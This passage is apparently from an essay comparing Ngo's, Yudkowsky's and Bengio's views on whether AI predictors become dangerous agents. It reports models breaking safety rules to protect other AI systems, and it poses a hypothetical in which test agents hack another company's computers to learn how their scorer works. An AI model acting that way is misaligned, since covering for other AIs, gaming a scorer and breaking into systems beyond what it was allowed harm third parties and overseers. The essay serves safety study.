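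The 2026 paper gives a mathematical argument that training would be unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause a disaster despite its safeguards, a predictor would have to underestimate harm on many related questions in a coordinated way. Suppose a disaster requires twenty such errors, each with a one-in-ten chance. The chance of all twenty is one in 10^20 if they are independent, but one in ten if a single bias causes them all. The argument therefore depends on the claim that nothing in training pushes the errors in the same harmful direction. Training that ignores consequences removes one obvious source of this pressure, and the paper assumes that any remaining connection is accidental and weak.

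Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. It also offers no protection against dangers that the data don't reveal, because it judges harm by the best estimate the data allow. They state what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. The proposal's safety argument has become more precise since 2025, but the paper has no trained system to show that a predictor built this way could compete with ordinary language models.

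Richens and colleagues' theorem suggests another way to get a predictor, by extracting the world-model from a capable agent. They hope this would help people check the agent's plans, but it would be little help to anyone who wanted to avoid building the agent.

### What happened after 2021

Since the dialogue, language models have developed partly as Ngo expected. Models trained to predict text acquired broad knowledge and some ability to reason before they could work independently for long. Developers then trained them further and connected them to tools. Their agency came largely from this later work, as one would expect if training mostly builds the traits it rewards.

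Yudkowsky's supporters can point out that little separation remained between capability, planning and goal pursuit, because the same networks that had learned to predict text could learn to act. In 2021 Yudkowsky thought dangerous AI was unlikely to resemble GPT-3, partly because GPT-3, unlike a game-playing program, couldn't search further when given more computation. GPT-3's successors have since acquired this ability, as reasoning models can work for longer on harder problems.

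We can't tell from this history whether agency would have appeared if nobody had tried to build it. As Bengio and colleagues describe, AI companies set out to build general agents, and competition favours systems that can act alone. A fair test would compare two models that are equally good at difficult research, only one of which had been trained to pursue long tasks. In practice, the most useful tasks are often long, so the company with the better predictor has a strong reason to turn it into an agent.

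Some recent behaviour by AI models fits neither side's argument well. *AI Safety* describes models that broke safety rules to protect other AI systems, although this didn't seem to help with the goals their users had set. The paper suggests that the models may have picked up human drives while learning to continue human text. If so, training to predict is less free of motives than Ngo hoped, because the drives came from the data and not from a reward for pursuing goals. They also wouldn't have come from solving hard problems, as Yudkowsky would expect. Scientist AI is meant to address drives learned from human text, which Ngo and Yudkowsky largely leave out of their arguments.

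### An imagined case

A hypothetical case shows how each side could read the same behaviour. Suppose developers test a group of AI agents on hacking, and the agents break into another company's computers. What the agents write suggests that they mainly want to find out how the test's scorer works.

Yudkowsky's side could compare this to the red and blue cars, because the skills needed for a hacking test work equally well on computers outside the test. The case also fits the argument from plan search. Learning how the scorer works would help with almost any task that has a score, so a system looking widely for ways to succeed is likely to come across the idea, even if it doesn't hate anyone or want power for its own sake.

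Defenders of Ngo's view could answer that these are agents with tools whose task is to break into things, so they are a poor test of what a system trained only to answer questions would do. Their apparent aim is also narrow. Agents trying to learn how a scorer works have much less use for lasting power than agents with large plans for the world, so on Ngo's 2020 list they might score high for planning and low for scale. Hundreds of systems pursuing a narrow aim together can still do a lot of damage.

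For Bengio's programme, the most interesting part is the imagined agents' motive. Training that rewards results gives a system a reason to care about whatever determines the reward, most obviously a scorer. A predictor trained on fixed data would have no such reason. But these agents want information, and they break into another company to get it. If a system can act, wanting to understand something can be reason enough to act. The Scientist AI design therefore relies on fixed data and keeps the choice of actions in separate software that people can inspect.

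Anyone investigating such a case would have to infer the agents' motive from what they wrote and did. The behaviour could come from a lasting interest in scores, which the agents would take into other work, or from a habit that appears only when something resembles a test. To tell these apart, investigators could give similar agents comparable tasks with no scorer to find. These tasks would serve the same purpose as the blue doors in the maze example.
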